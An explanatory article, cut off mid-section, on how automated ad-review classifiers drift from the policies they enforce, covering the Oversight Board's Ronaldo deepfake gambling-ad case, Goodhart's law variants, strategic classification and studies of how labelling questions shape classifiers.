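# Proxy failure in automated ad review: how classifiers diverge from the content policy they enforce

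## How automated ad review works and where it departs from the policy

Ad review is how an online platform decides whether an advertisement may run. The largest platforms receive billions of ads, too many for people to review, so software makes most of the decisions. It usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely an ad or advertiser is to violate a policy. Engineers train the classifier on past verdicts, and the platform acts on whatever scores above a chosen level. The classifier works from proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the intended policy, such as a reviewer's recorded verdict or the age of an account. The intended policy itself, meaning what the platform or a lawmaker wants kept out of advertising, never enters the system directly. Proxy failure happens when an ad satisfies the proxies but violates the intended policy.

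*AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, describes a case from Brazil. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to urge people to download an app for Plinko, a game in which players win prizes by dropping a ball down a pegboard. An AI imitation of his voice promised average players more money than a schoolteacher or a bus driver earns. The voice didn't match the lips on screen, and the download link led to a different game. Someone had also paid Facebook to "boost" the post, which turned it into an ad. Meta, which owns Facebook, forbids ads that use a famous person's image and misleading tactics as bait, and it describes its review system as designed to check every ad before it goes live, but this ad still ran. When the Board searched Meta's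 public ad archive for "Plinko app", it found more than 3,900 active ads, several of them with similar fake endorsements.

### From submission to appeal

Review starts automatically when an advertiser creates or edits an ad. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, the check covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and the page the ad leads to. The ad's status changes from "Under review" to "Eligible" or "Disapproved", in most cases within one business day. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a similar process, which relies "primarily" on automated tools, usually finishes within 24 hours and may also check whom the ad targets. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that by the end of 2025 the company was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a common format for text ads in search results,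 when advertisers submitted them.

Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes the company's AI as "modeled on human reviewers' decisions". The AI either removes violating content itself or, when the verdict depends on context, flags the ad for trained operators. Their verdicts then help build the training data for the next models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Review Process Uses AI & Human Evaluation For Policy Violations* (2025) reported that Google added this description to its policy documentation in March 2025. The mid-2026 version of Google's *Advertising Policies* keeps the description and adds that specially trained experts often handle complex or severe cases.

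Reviewers' verdicts shape the model, and the model's scores determine which ads reviewers see. Ads that the model passes with high confidence get no human verdict, so this process doesn't correct any mistakes among them. Unless corrections arrive by some other route, the training data will tend to be thinnest where the model is most wrong. Google does have other routes, since Google (2025) listed user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings among its evidence in a March 2025 notice. Having people check a random sample of passed ads would also help, though Google doesn't mention this in its public account.

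Meta may review a live ad again at any time, and anyone who sees the ad can report it. An advertiser whose ad is rejected can edit it, in which case it counts as a new ad, or request another review. Wrongful blocks, where review stops a permitted ad, therefore get more attention than missed violations, where review lets a violating ad run. A wrongly blocked advertiser has money at stake and can request a review, but a missed violation comes to light only if other people report it and the platform reads their reports. More than 50 users reported the Ronaldo post, which drew over 600,000 views. Meta prioritised neither the complaint that led to the case nor the follow-up appeal for human review. It eventually disabled the ad, but the underlying post stayed up until the Oversight Board took the case, because finding that an ad broke the rules did not trigger a check of the post.

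### The chain of substitutions

Automated ad review applies a platform's intended policy through a series of proxies. The written policy stands in for the intended policy, reviewer guidelines for the written policy, labels for the guidelines, and a classifier's score for the labels. A threshold then turns the score into an action against an ad, a page or an advertiser, and the platform publishes the total. Each step makes the policy easier to apply to billions of ads but can lose part of what the platform intended.

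A written ad policy has to cover ads that nobody has made yet. Meta's fraud rule for ads bans "identified deceptive or misleading practices", which leaves out new kinds of deception until someone identifies them. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by the British communications regulator of how platforms handle users' posts, explains that a broad ban catches harmless material, while a narrow one misses harmful material just outside its wording. Platforms respond by rewriting their policies, and Google made 35 policy updates in 2025.

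**Reviewer guidelines.** Ofcom found that published rules are often too general to settle unclear cases, so some companies write longer internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and examples, which may stay unpublished. These guidelines can prevent most reviewers from enforcing a published rule. Meta's rules for posts ban posing as a famous person in order to defraud, but only specialised teams could enforce that ban. The ordinary reviewers who handle most cases could not enforce it, even against obvious fakes. Meta's reason was that reviewers in different regions would interpret "fake persona" differently. In its August 2025 reply to the Oversight Board, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, Meta said it was still assessing whether it could enforce the rule more widely, with tools for matching celebrities' faces.

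**Labels.** A label is the recorded verdict, violating or not, on one example. Reducing a reviewer's judgement to a single yes or no loses much of its detail. Reviewers also differ in accuracy, which *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) attributes to ambiguous cases, missing local context, uneven familiarity with the policy and fast-changing rules. Human labels are slow to collect, and Google's engineers acknowledge in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024) that systems built on them often struggle to keep up with new ads and rules.

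One way around the shortage is to use distilled labels, which a larger model produces instead of a person. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for Google's "Non-Family Safe" policy, which restricts nudity, sexual merchandise and sexually suggestive images. Policy experts turned the policy into questions for a large model, such as whether an image contains sexually suggestive content, and kept the wording that did best on a small labelled set. From 400 million ad images gathered over 30 days, the system picked about 400,000 for the model to label, then copied each label to near-identical images. Copying doubled the number of images labelled as violating. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an earlier model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the violating views of image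 ads under that policy. However, each label records a model's answer to a question about an image, and copying it assumes that similar-looking images should get the same label even if the ads around them differ.

A classifier's score depends on whatever signals help predict the label, whether or not the policy mentions them. Google says its models draw on account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns. No rule forbids a new account from advertising, but account age is a useful signal because it correlates with fraud. It will mislead when a new account is honest or an old one is fraudulent. Meta also relied on a proxy for the Ronaldo video, which carried no "AI" notice before its removal. Meta explained that the file lacked the industry's standard markers of AI generation and that the uploader had not declared it as AI-generated. The video was plainly fake even without those markers.

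The **threshold** is the score above which the platform acts. To set it, the platform must decide how many missed violations to accept for each wrongful block avoided, and better engineering cannot remove that decision. Meta set its threshold for fraud at 95% certainty, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025).

**Unit of enforcement.** Suppose review misses one violating ad in twenty. If its mistakes were independent, an advertiser who submitted twenty violating ads could expect one to run. Near-copies tend to get the same verdict, so the real chance of getting an ad through is lower. Even so, Wallace, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, report that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent verdicts by making many similar ads in the hope that some get through. They instead judged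 the advertiser as a whole, building a profile from its ads, web domains and targeting, and asking a language model whether such an advertiser was likely to break a given policy. The method was 95% accurate on a small test set. It is also a proxy, because it uses who sent the ad to judge what the ad contains, and a respectable advertiser's bad ad may benefit. Acting on ads alone can still let many violations through. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, traced many of those ads, which promoted tools for making fake nude images of people without their consent, to repeat offenders who were easy to detect.

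Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads and stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them. The same page also says that Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they served. The first percentage is a share of the ads Google caught, while the second is a share of all violating ads, including those nobody has found. If a platform caught only one violating ad in ten, but caught nearly all of those before anyone saw them, the first figure would be true and the second would be far too high.

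Counts of suspended accounts are also hard to interpret. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Google suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024. Google attributes the drop to better precision and says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80%, but the total would also fall if Google missed more bad advertisers.

### Goodhart's law and three explanations for a missed violation

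Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its aim once people or machines optimise for the proxy. In ad review, engineers optimise by adjusting a model until its verdicts match the labels, and dishonest advertisers do so by adjusting their ads until they pass. Once fraudsters find out that the review system uses a particular signal, that signal becomes less useful for separating them from honest businesses.

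Some bad ads run because of ordinary classifier error rather than Goodhart's law. In these cases the labels are sound, but the model was trained on too few examples or the scam closely resembles an honest offer. Better data or a better model reduces these errors.

Sometimes the model reproduces its training labels accurately, but the labels omit part of the policy. More training on the same labels does not fix this and may make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The solution is to change the guidelines or the labels.

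Sometimes the model correctly gave a violating ad a high score, but the company had set its threshold for action even higher. Whether that threshold was right depends on how many honest advertisers a company should be willing to block, and that is more a matter of values and money than of machine learning.

The Ronaldo ad is consistent with all of these explanations. The classifier may have missed the mismatch between lips and voice. Or it may have learned from the verdicts of ordinary reviewers, who had no power to act against fake celebrities, so its training examples would have labeled them as permitted. The Oversight Board thought Meta was probably letting through large amounts of scam content to avoid blocking a small number of genuine endorsements. The Board's decision does not give the ad's score, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

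### Precision, recall and prevalence

A classifier's recall is the share of violating ads that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged ads that violate the policy. Prevalence is either the share of all ads that violate the policy or the share of ad views that go to violating ads. These two shares can be very different if a few violating ads reach large audiences.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 ads, 1% violate the policy. The classifier catches 95% of the violating ads and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

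| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%. More than half of the flagged ads are wrongful blocks, from a classifier that gets about 99% of all ads right. The reason is that permitted ads outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the larger group yields as many flags as a high success rate on the smaller. With recall *r*, prevalence *p* and a share *f* of permitted ads wrongly flagged,

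precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If prevalence falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, precision drops to about 9%. To reach 95% precision at the original prevalence and recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 500 of the 990,000 permitted ads, or about one in 2,000. Few classifiers can do that without missing more violations, which is why platforms are tempted to set high thresholds. A count of blocked ads can also hide these errors, since this platform could announce that it blocked 19,400 ads without disclosing that 9,900 of them were permitted.

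These figures all depend on the labels being right. Suppose another 2,000 of the million ads break the intended policy, but reviewers following their guidelines would mark them permitted, as Meta's ordinary reviewers had to do with fake celebrities. The company's test would still measure recall at 95%. Under the intended policy, there are 12,000 violating ads, and the classifier catches the original 9,500 plus perhaps 20 of the others by accident, so recall is about 79%. The test would count those 20 as wrongful blocks.

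## Theory: why selecting ads by a proxy lets violations through

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, most of which can affect a platform even if every advertiser is honest. In the paper's model, a regulator can't observe the goal *G* directly, so it accepts every case where a proxy *M* reaches a cutoff *c*. For ad review, *G* is how well an ad complies with the intended policy. *M* is the classifier's violation score reversed, so ads that look cleaner to the classifier score higher, and an ad runs if *M* ≥ *c*.

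### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The simplest variant is *regressional*, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error. An ad can reach the cutoff because it complies well or because the error is in its favour, and selecting for high scores selects for both. Suppose compliance and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across ads. An ad that scores 2 units cleaner than average will then be only about 1 unit cleaner, and the rest of the difference is error. The violating ads that reach the public are those the classifier's error favoured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the usual size of the errors can discount high scores accordingly. That helps a platform estimate how many violations got through, but it doesn't identify them.

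*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes cases into a range where the learned relationship no longer holds. For example, a classifier may have learned from ordinary ads that fewer risky words mean fewer violations. It would then rate an ad with no words as the safest, but a wordless picture of a banned product is still a violation. This can happen because the model is too simple, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve, or because the real relationship changes, as when wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the gauge starts to read low. Testing on ordinary ads doesn't reveal either problem, so extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

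In the *causal* variant, the platform's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Suppose ads with a risk warning have rarely broken the rules, because careful advertisers were the ones adding them. If the platform then adds a warning to every financial ad automatically, the ads become no more honest, and the classifier loses a useful signal. Editing software carries a similar risk. *R^3* (2026), for instance, rewrites non-compliant ad copy to pass compliance checks. If an edit removed only the words that a check detects, *M* would rise but *G* would not change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "causal" more loosely, for cases without any intervention. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting the longest ones increases length without improving quality.

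Only the *adversarial* variant needs an opponent, someone with different goals who acts on the proxy knowing how the regulator will use it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the platform's proxy is its goal plus an error *X*, and the opponent looks for cases where *X* multiplied by the opponent's own goal is large. Across all possible ads, a scam's profit may be unrelated to the classifier's error. Once fraudsters pick ads where both profit and error are high, the most profitable scams become over-represented among the classifier's mistakes. Incentives can have a similar effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding them. A platform that gave trusted accounts a lighter review would likewise give fraudsters a reason to acquire such accounts.

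A platform that drove away every fraudster would therefore remove only the adversarial errors, and it would still run some violating ads.

### When advertisers respond to the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the adversarial case into a game between "Jury", here the platform, and "Contestant", here the advertiser. Ads come from a population with distribution *D*, and a true rule *h* gives each permitted ad +1 and each violating ad −1. The platform moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which also outputs +1 or −1. An advertiser with ad *x* can then replace it with another ad *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). If Δ(*x*) is the ad that the advertiser finally submits, the payoffs are:

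- platform: the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)
- advertiser: the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

Approval raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so the advertiser changes a blocked ad only if some approved ad costs less than 2 to reach. It then picks the approved ad that costs least to reach.

The main result concerns "separable" costs, *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest case, every ad has a price *g*, and the advertiser pays any increase in price, while moving to a cheaper ad is free. Hardt and colleagues prove that a plain threshold on price is then optimal for the platform. An efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples, even when the true rule is computationally hard to learn. Suppose the ads that ought to run are those priced above 5, and approval is worth 2 to each advertiser. With a threshold at 5, every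 advertiser between 3 and 5 will pay to reach it. With a threshold at 7, only advertisers who start above 5 can afford to reach it. Every verdict is then correct, but honest advertisers between 5 and 7 must spend money to get approval they already deserved.

Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this assumption, for any two cases, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. Turning an investment scam into an honest loan ad would normally cost something, and so would the reverse. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, even if the platform knows the correct label of every ad. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) aims only for a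 local optimum because finding the global one is intractable.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. They assumed that spammers could easily change word counts and capital letters but would be reluctant to remove links and phone numbers, since spam without contact details loses much of its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the simulated gaming was slight and their estimates of how hard each feature is to change were partly wrong. But they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones, and they call the estimates behind those calculations "rather arbitrary". The experiment therefore supports the method's logic more than its performance against real spammers.

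Platforms don't publish their classifiers, but outsiders can often learn a rule from its verdicts, and advertisers get a verdict on every ad they submit. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the game for social media posts. Users in its model gain by moving their posts towards a harmful trend, but incur a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from what they originally meant. If the filter would block a user's preferred post but accept the original, the user moves to the nearest point on the filter's boundary. If it would block the original too, the user either moves to the boundary or leaves the post to be blocked.

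Posts therefore collect at the boundary. Ahmadi and colleagues welcome this because the filter keeps people closer to what they first meant to express, and they recommend a threshold with a lot of content near it. For ad review, the crowding looks more like a problem, because small errors in the classifier would determine whether many ads are approved.

### Features that cause a violation and features that accompany it

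In the original game, the platform's payoff depends on the advertiser's first ad. If the advertiser deletes a false claim and resubmits, approval counts as a mistake, even though the ad that runs is fine. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, fix this by separating improvement from gaming. Both change the classifier's prediction, but only improvement changes the true label. Telling them apart requires working out how changing the features that the advertiser changed would affect the true label.

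An ad might promise guaranteed investment returns and come from an account opened yesterday. The promise makes the ad a violation, while the account's age only correlates with fraud. A fraudster can get the same ad past a classifier that relies on account age by using an older account. To get past one that relies on the promise, they have to remove the promise, which also removes the violation. Fraudsters also want to keep the promise because it attracts victims. Features that cause a violation are therefore harder to game, because changing them tends to fix the ad and fraudsters have more to lose by changing them.

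This advantage holds only if the classifier detects the promise itself. A classifier that detects phrases from a list is using a proxy, and an ad can make the same promise in other words.

A feature that is merely correlated with the true label can still be useful. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier looks only at a by-product of the true label and still induces improvement, because changing the cause and the by-product together is easier than changing the by-product alone. Viewer complaints could behave this way in ad review. They don't make an ad deceptive, but penalising them encourages honest ads if honesty is the easiest way to reduce complaints. If suppressing complaints is easier, advertisers will do that instead.

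A platform generally can't use its archive of past verdicts to work out which features are causes. Miller and colleagues prove that a reliable method for designing classifiers that induce improvement could also be used to determine the direction of cause and effect between features, which generally can't be done from observational data alone. They don't consider this an impossibility result, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. But if a platform's records show that fraud comes from new accounts, it still can't tell from them what fraudsters would do once it started penalising new accounts.

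*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best choice. Its main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and the same reasoning applies to advertising. Suppose a platform checks ads for complaints and landing-page quality. An hour spent fixing a misleading offer improves an advertiser's score by 2 points on each check, while an hour of cosmetic work improves only one check, by 3 points. If the platform uses only that check, cosmetic work earns more, 3 points to 2, but if it adds the two checks together, fixing the offer earns more, 4 points to 3.

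If cosmetic work earned 5 points an hour, no weighting of the two checks would help, because disguising the more heavily weighted one would always earn more per hour than an honest repair. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if some rule that never penalises a better result can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. Combining proxies therefore helps when one honest change improves several of them and an advertiser would have to fake each separately.

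In their setting, however, an advertiser would want only a high score. This fits a careless but legitimate business better than a fraudster, who has no use for an honest ad even if it scores well. They also assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into results. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to an advertiser's position because its agents need only a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the classifier.

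### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also omit something, as when reviewers' guidelines tell them to mark a kind of violation as permitted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and *L* attributes, all of which a person values, and a machine that maximises a proxy covering only *J* of them. In ad review, the attributes could be how well the system catches each kind of violation, and the machine could be the process of tuning that system on a fixed budget. Effort spent on catching a kind of violation with no labels does not raise the test score.

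If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as one is above its minimum, the machine can take a little from it and add to something in the proxy. This may still be a good outcome overall if the gains are large enough. The main theorem guarantees a bad outcome under these conditions:

- The person's utility *U* and the resource constraint *C* are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better and uses up more resources. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers.
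- For every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The machine pushes the proxy all the way towards its highest attainable value.

Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation must eventually leave the person worse off than that level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Without it, some proxy and some path of optimisation can avoid the loss.

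The last two conditions are doubtful for ad review. Recall on an unlabelled kind of scam can't fall below zero, which limits the damage on that measure. Victims' financial losses can get much worse, but whether they can get bad enough is an empirical question. Engineers also stop tuning at some point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose proxy includes ad revenue and engagement quality but leaves out diversity and community well-being. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so stopping early enough would leave it higher than at the start. They also show that regularly changing the proxy can keep utility rising if the machine doesn't waste resources or move faster than people can react.

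Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach the milder conclusion, without needing such a floor, that an agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits. They assume that effort is finite and has diminishing returns, that the evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and that the agent responds partly to the evaluation, whose share of influence they call λ, and partly to the real goal.

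Suppose two kinds of violation do equal harm, only one has labels, and the benefit of work on each grows with the square root of the effort. A team that cared only about the real goal would split its effort evenly. If λ is one half and the evaluation assigns the correct value to the labelled kind, the split becomes 80 to 20 in favour of the labelled kind, and the total benefit drops by about 5%. As λ approaches 1, the unlabelled kind gets almost no effort and the loss approaches 29%. Wang and Huang propose calculating such distortions before a system goes into use. For ad review, someone would have to put a value on each omitted kind of violation, which is hard for scams that nobody has thought of yet.

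### Many attempts with one ad

Even a small error rate per ad can give an advertiser a good chance of getting a violating ad approved. If each of 50 variants has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so at least one passes 64% of the time. With *n* variants and a pass rate *p*, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This table changes the other assumptions but keeps the 50 variants, except where the platform closes the account first.

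| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ | 64% |
| Five groups of near-copies, with one verdict per group | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 10% |
| One verdict for all 50 variants | 0.02 | 2% |
| A tenth of campaigns have a 20% pass rate per variant, the rest 0% | 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵⁰) | 10% |
| Pass rate rises to 4% after 25 attempts | 1 − 0.98²⁵ × 0.96²⁵ | 78% |
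| Platform recognises and blocks 90% of resubmissions | 1 − 0.98 × 0.998⁴⁹ | 11% |
| Platform closes the account after three blocked ads | 1 − 0.98³ | 6% |
| Same rule, but the advertiser has ten unlinked accounts | 1 − 0.98³⁰ | 45% |

Verdicts on similar ads are probably correlated, but not perfectly. Near-copies tend to get the same verdict, but if they always did, the bad advertisers whom Google's engineers describe would gain nothing by submitting many similar ads. Advertisers also relaunch ads, as some did with political ads in Hungary.

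An average pass rate can hide large differences between campaigns. In the fourth row the average is still 2%, but success is almost certain for the campaigns that the classifier handles badly and impossible for the others, so more attempts would barely change the 10%. However, an advertiser who learns from rejections what to change can do better than if the attempts were independent.

A platform could test whether verdicts within a campaign are independent by having people judge a sample of ads from campaigns of 50 variants, then estimating the share of campaigns that got no violating ad through. If verdicts are independent and the pass rate is 2%, that share should be about 36%. A share of 90% at the same average pass rate would mean the verdicts are far from independent.

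Linking resubmissions helps because it gives the advertiser fewer fresh attempts, but it helps less if the advertiser can start again under another name. The benefit also depends on which verdicts the platform copies. If it copies both approvals and blocks to all 50 variants, an average of one violating ad per campaign still runs, the same as with independent verdicts, because all 50 run one time in fifty and none run otherwise. Copying only the blocks avoids this, but it also spreads each wrongful block to every variant of a compliant ad.

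### How large the gap is

The 2% pass rate is invented, and no theorem gives a real one. Calculating it would require knowing the advertiser's costs in the strategic game, or λ in the effort model. Even the direction of the effect can depend on facts a platform may not know. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

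Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal. When both follow the normal curve and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, raising the cutoff *m* keeps improving the average goal, which grows roughly as

*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* and *b* are the variances of the goal and the discrepancy and *c* is their covariance. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still falls towards zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving. They also give an example in which extreme discrepancies are common and tend to accompany low values of the goal. There, raising the cutoff drives the average goal towards its minimum.

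A stricter cutoff could thus make a platform's ads cleaner or dirtier on average, depending on how often its classifier is badly wrong about the ads it rates cleanest. The platform can find that out only by having people check those ads against the intended policy.

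## Studies of labels and features: what classifiers learn in place of the policy

Even when people check ads against the intended policy, their verdicts depend on what they are asked. A platform can ask whether an ad contains something the policy bans, such as obscene language, or whether it breaks the policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that these two questions often get different answers, even though the answers should match if the policy bans all obscene language.

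### Asking about features or about the rule

The experiment used four made-up rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. Each banned three features. A dog, for instance, broke the building's rules if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. Balagopalan and colleagues gathered 2,000 photos or comments for each rulebook, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the "descriptive" condition, people saw no rule and only marked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a person's answer as a violation if it included any of them. In the "normative" condition, other people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their decision.

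People who saw only the features gave answers that amounted to a violation more often than people who judged the rule. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, it was significant for 63%. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

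Knowing the setting doesn't explain the gap. A third group marked features after learning where the clothes would be worn, such as an office or school, and their answers still differed from those of people judging the rule. Asking about "compliance" instead of violation or changing the order of the questions made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone.

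People may also consider a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people used both a rule's wording and its purpose to decide whether someone had broken it. A charity's ad for people with a gambling problem might show a slot machine. A feature checklist would record gambling imagery, but few people would say the ad promotes gambling.

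Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either feature labels or rule-based labels, then compared the classifiers' decisions with people's judgments of whether each item broke the rule. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On forum comments, switching to rule-based labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

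Some labels used in ad review, such as Google's distilled labels, record a large model's answers to questions about features. A classifier trained on these answers may be stricter than a person applying the policy, and so block ads that the policy allows. If the platform then raised the classifier's threshold to reduce complaints from advertisers, it would miss more violating ads.

The size of the effect for ads is unknown, because none of the rulebooks concerned advertising. The researchers also picked items that arguably had at least one banned feature, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary content. They left out features that depend on intent or specialist knowledge, which are often what makes an ad deceptive.

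No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest later study, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of items labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and models trained on those labels made different predictions. This supports the idea that a form's design affects the model, but the study didn't compare factual questions with rule-based ones.

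### When advertisers and viewers disagree

Balagopalan and colleagues' participants shared a written rule, but Sosnovik and Goga (2021) found in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* that platforms defined political ads differently. Facebook and TikTok counted ads about social issues, such as immigration or climate change, while Google and Twitter did not. Facebook also relied on advertisers to declare their own political ads, which then ran with a "Paid for by" notice.

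Sosnovik and Goga studied 54,600 Facebook ads that volunteers in the United States saw between June 2018 and May 2020. The volunteers had installed a browser extension from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, which collected ads from their feeds and let them vote on whether each was political. Each of these ads had at least three votes. The volunteers voted without instructions and could see the "Paid for by" notice, which may have swayed them. Another 9,000 ads, from a similar tool called AdAnalyst, had no votes and served mainly as non-political examples.

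Volunteers split on about half of the ads. They also often disagreed with advertisers. Only 83% of the ads that advertisers had declared political were also considered political by most volunteers, and advertisers had not declared about 2,400 ads that at least half of the volunteers called political. The sample can't show how common such undeclared ads are on Facebook, because ProPublica shared only ads that had a notice or at least one political vote.

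Sosnovik and Goga paid online workers to answer questions based on Facebook's definition about a sample of 2,300 ads, with the notices hidden, to find out what the disputed ads were about. Of the undeclared ads that every volunteer had called political, 72% concerned a political figure, a party or an election, so Facebook's rules required the advertisers to declare them. Where volunteers had been less certain, most undeclared ads were about social issues. For example, two-thirds of the volunteers who judged a World Food Programme petition to let food into Yemen thought it was political, but the organisation hadn't declared it. The charity ChildFund International had declared an ad about a girl who "wants a childhood free of worry", though no volunteer considered it political.

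Declarations may not be independent of Facebook's classifiers either. Sosnovik and Goga point out that an advertiser might declare an ad only because Facebook's enforcement system required it. A classifier trained on declarations would then learn partly from an earlier system's mistakes.

Sosnovik and Goga next trained four simple classifiers that used only the ads' text. All four learned from the same 7,500 non-political examples, but the roughly 8,000 political ones came from a different source each time: advertisers' declarations, unanimous votes, majority votes, or ads with at least one political vote. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of non-political ads. Each was at least 95% accurate when tested on the kind of labels it had learned from, so those scores alone give little reason to prefer one source of labels to another.

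The classifiers' results on other ads differed more. The last four columns show the share of ads each classifier flagged in the half of the data held out for testing.

| Volunteers who called the ad political | Ads | Declared by advertiser | Trained on declarations | Trained on unanimous votes | Trained on majority votes | Trained on at least one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,000 | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 94% |
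| At least half, but not all | 19,700 | 93% | 94% | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Fewer than half | 7,600 | 74% | 86% | 67% | 89% | 84% |
| None | 1,300 | 100% | 85% | 60% | 89% | 83% |

The choice of labels barely mattered for ads that everyone considered political. For ads that only a minority considered political, the classifier trained on unanimous votes flagged 67%, and the one trained on majority votes flagged 89%. There was no agreed set of correct labels to show which classifier was better.

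Sosnovik and Goga also measured the overlap between the ads flagged by the classifier trained on declarations and those flagged by the one trained on majority votes. The overlap was 97% for the undisputed ads, but only 82% for ads with no political votes. This measure leaves out ads that neither classifier flagged, so it makes the two look further apart than they were. Combined with the rates in the table, it implies that the classifiers disagreed on about 1% of the undisputed ads and 10% of those with no political votes.

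All four classifiers flagged most of the ads that no volunteer had called political. One likely reason is that the non-political examples came from ordinary Facebook feeds and were probably mostly commercial. The classifiers may have learned to separate charities and campaign groups from shops, which is easier than separating political ads from the rest.

### Promotional cues and the legal rule

Studies of classifiers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is high only if both are high:

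F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

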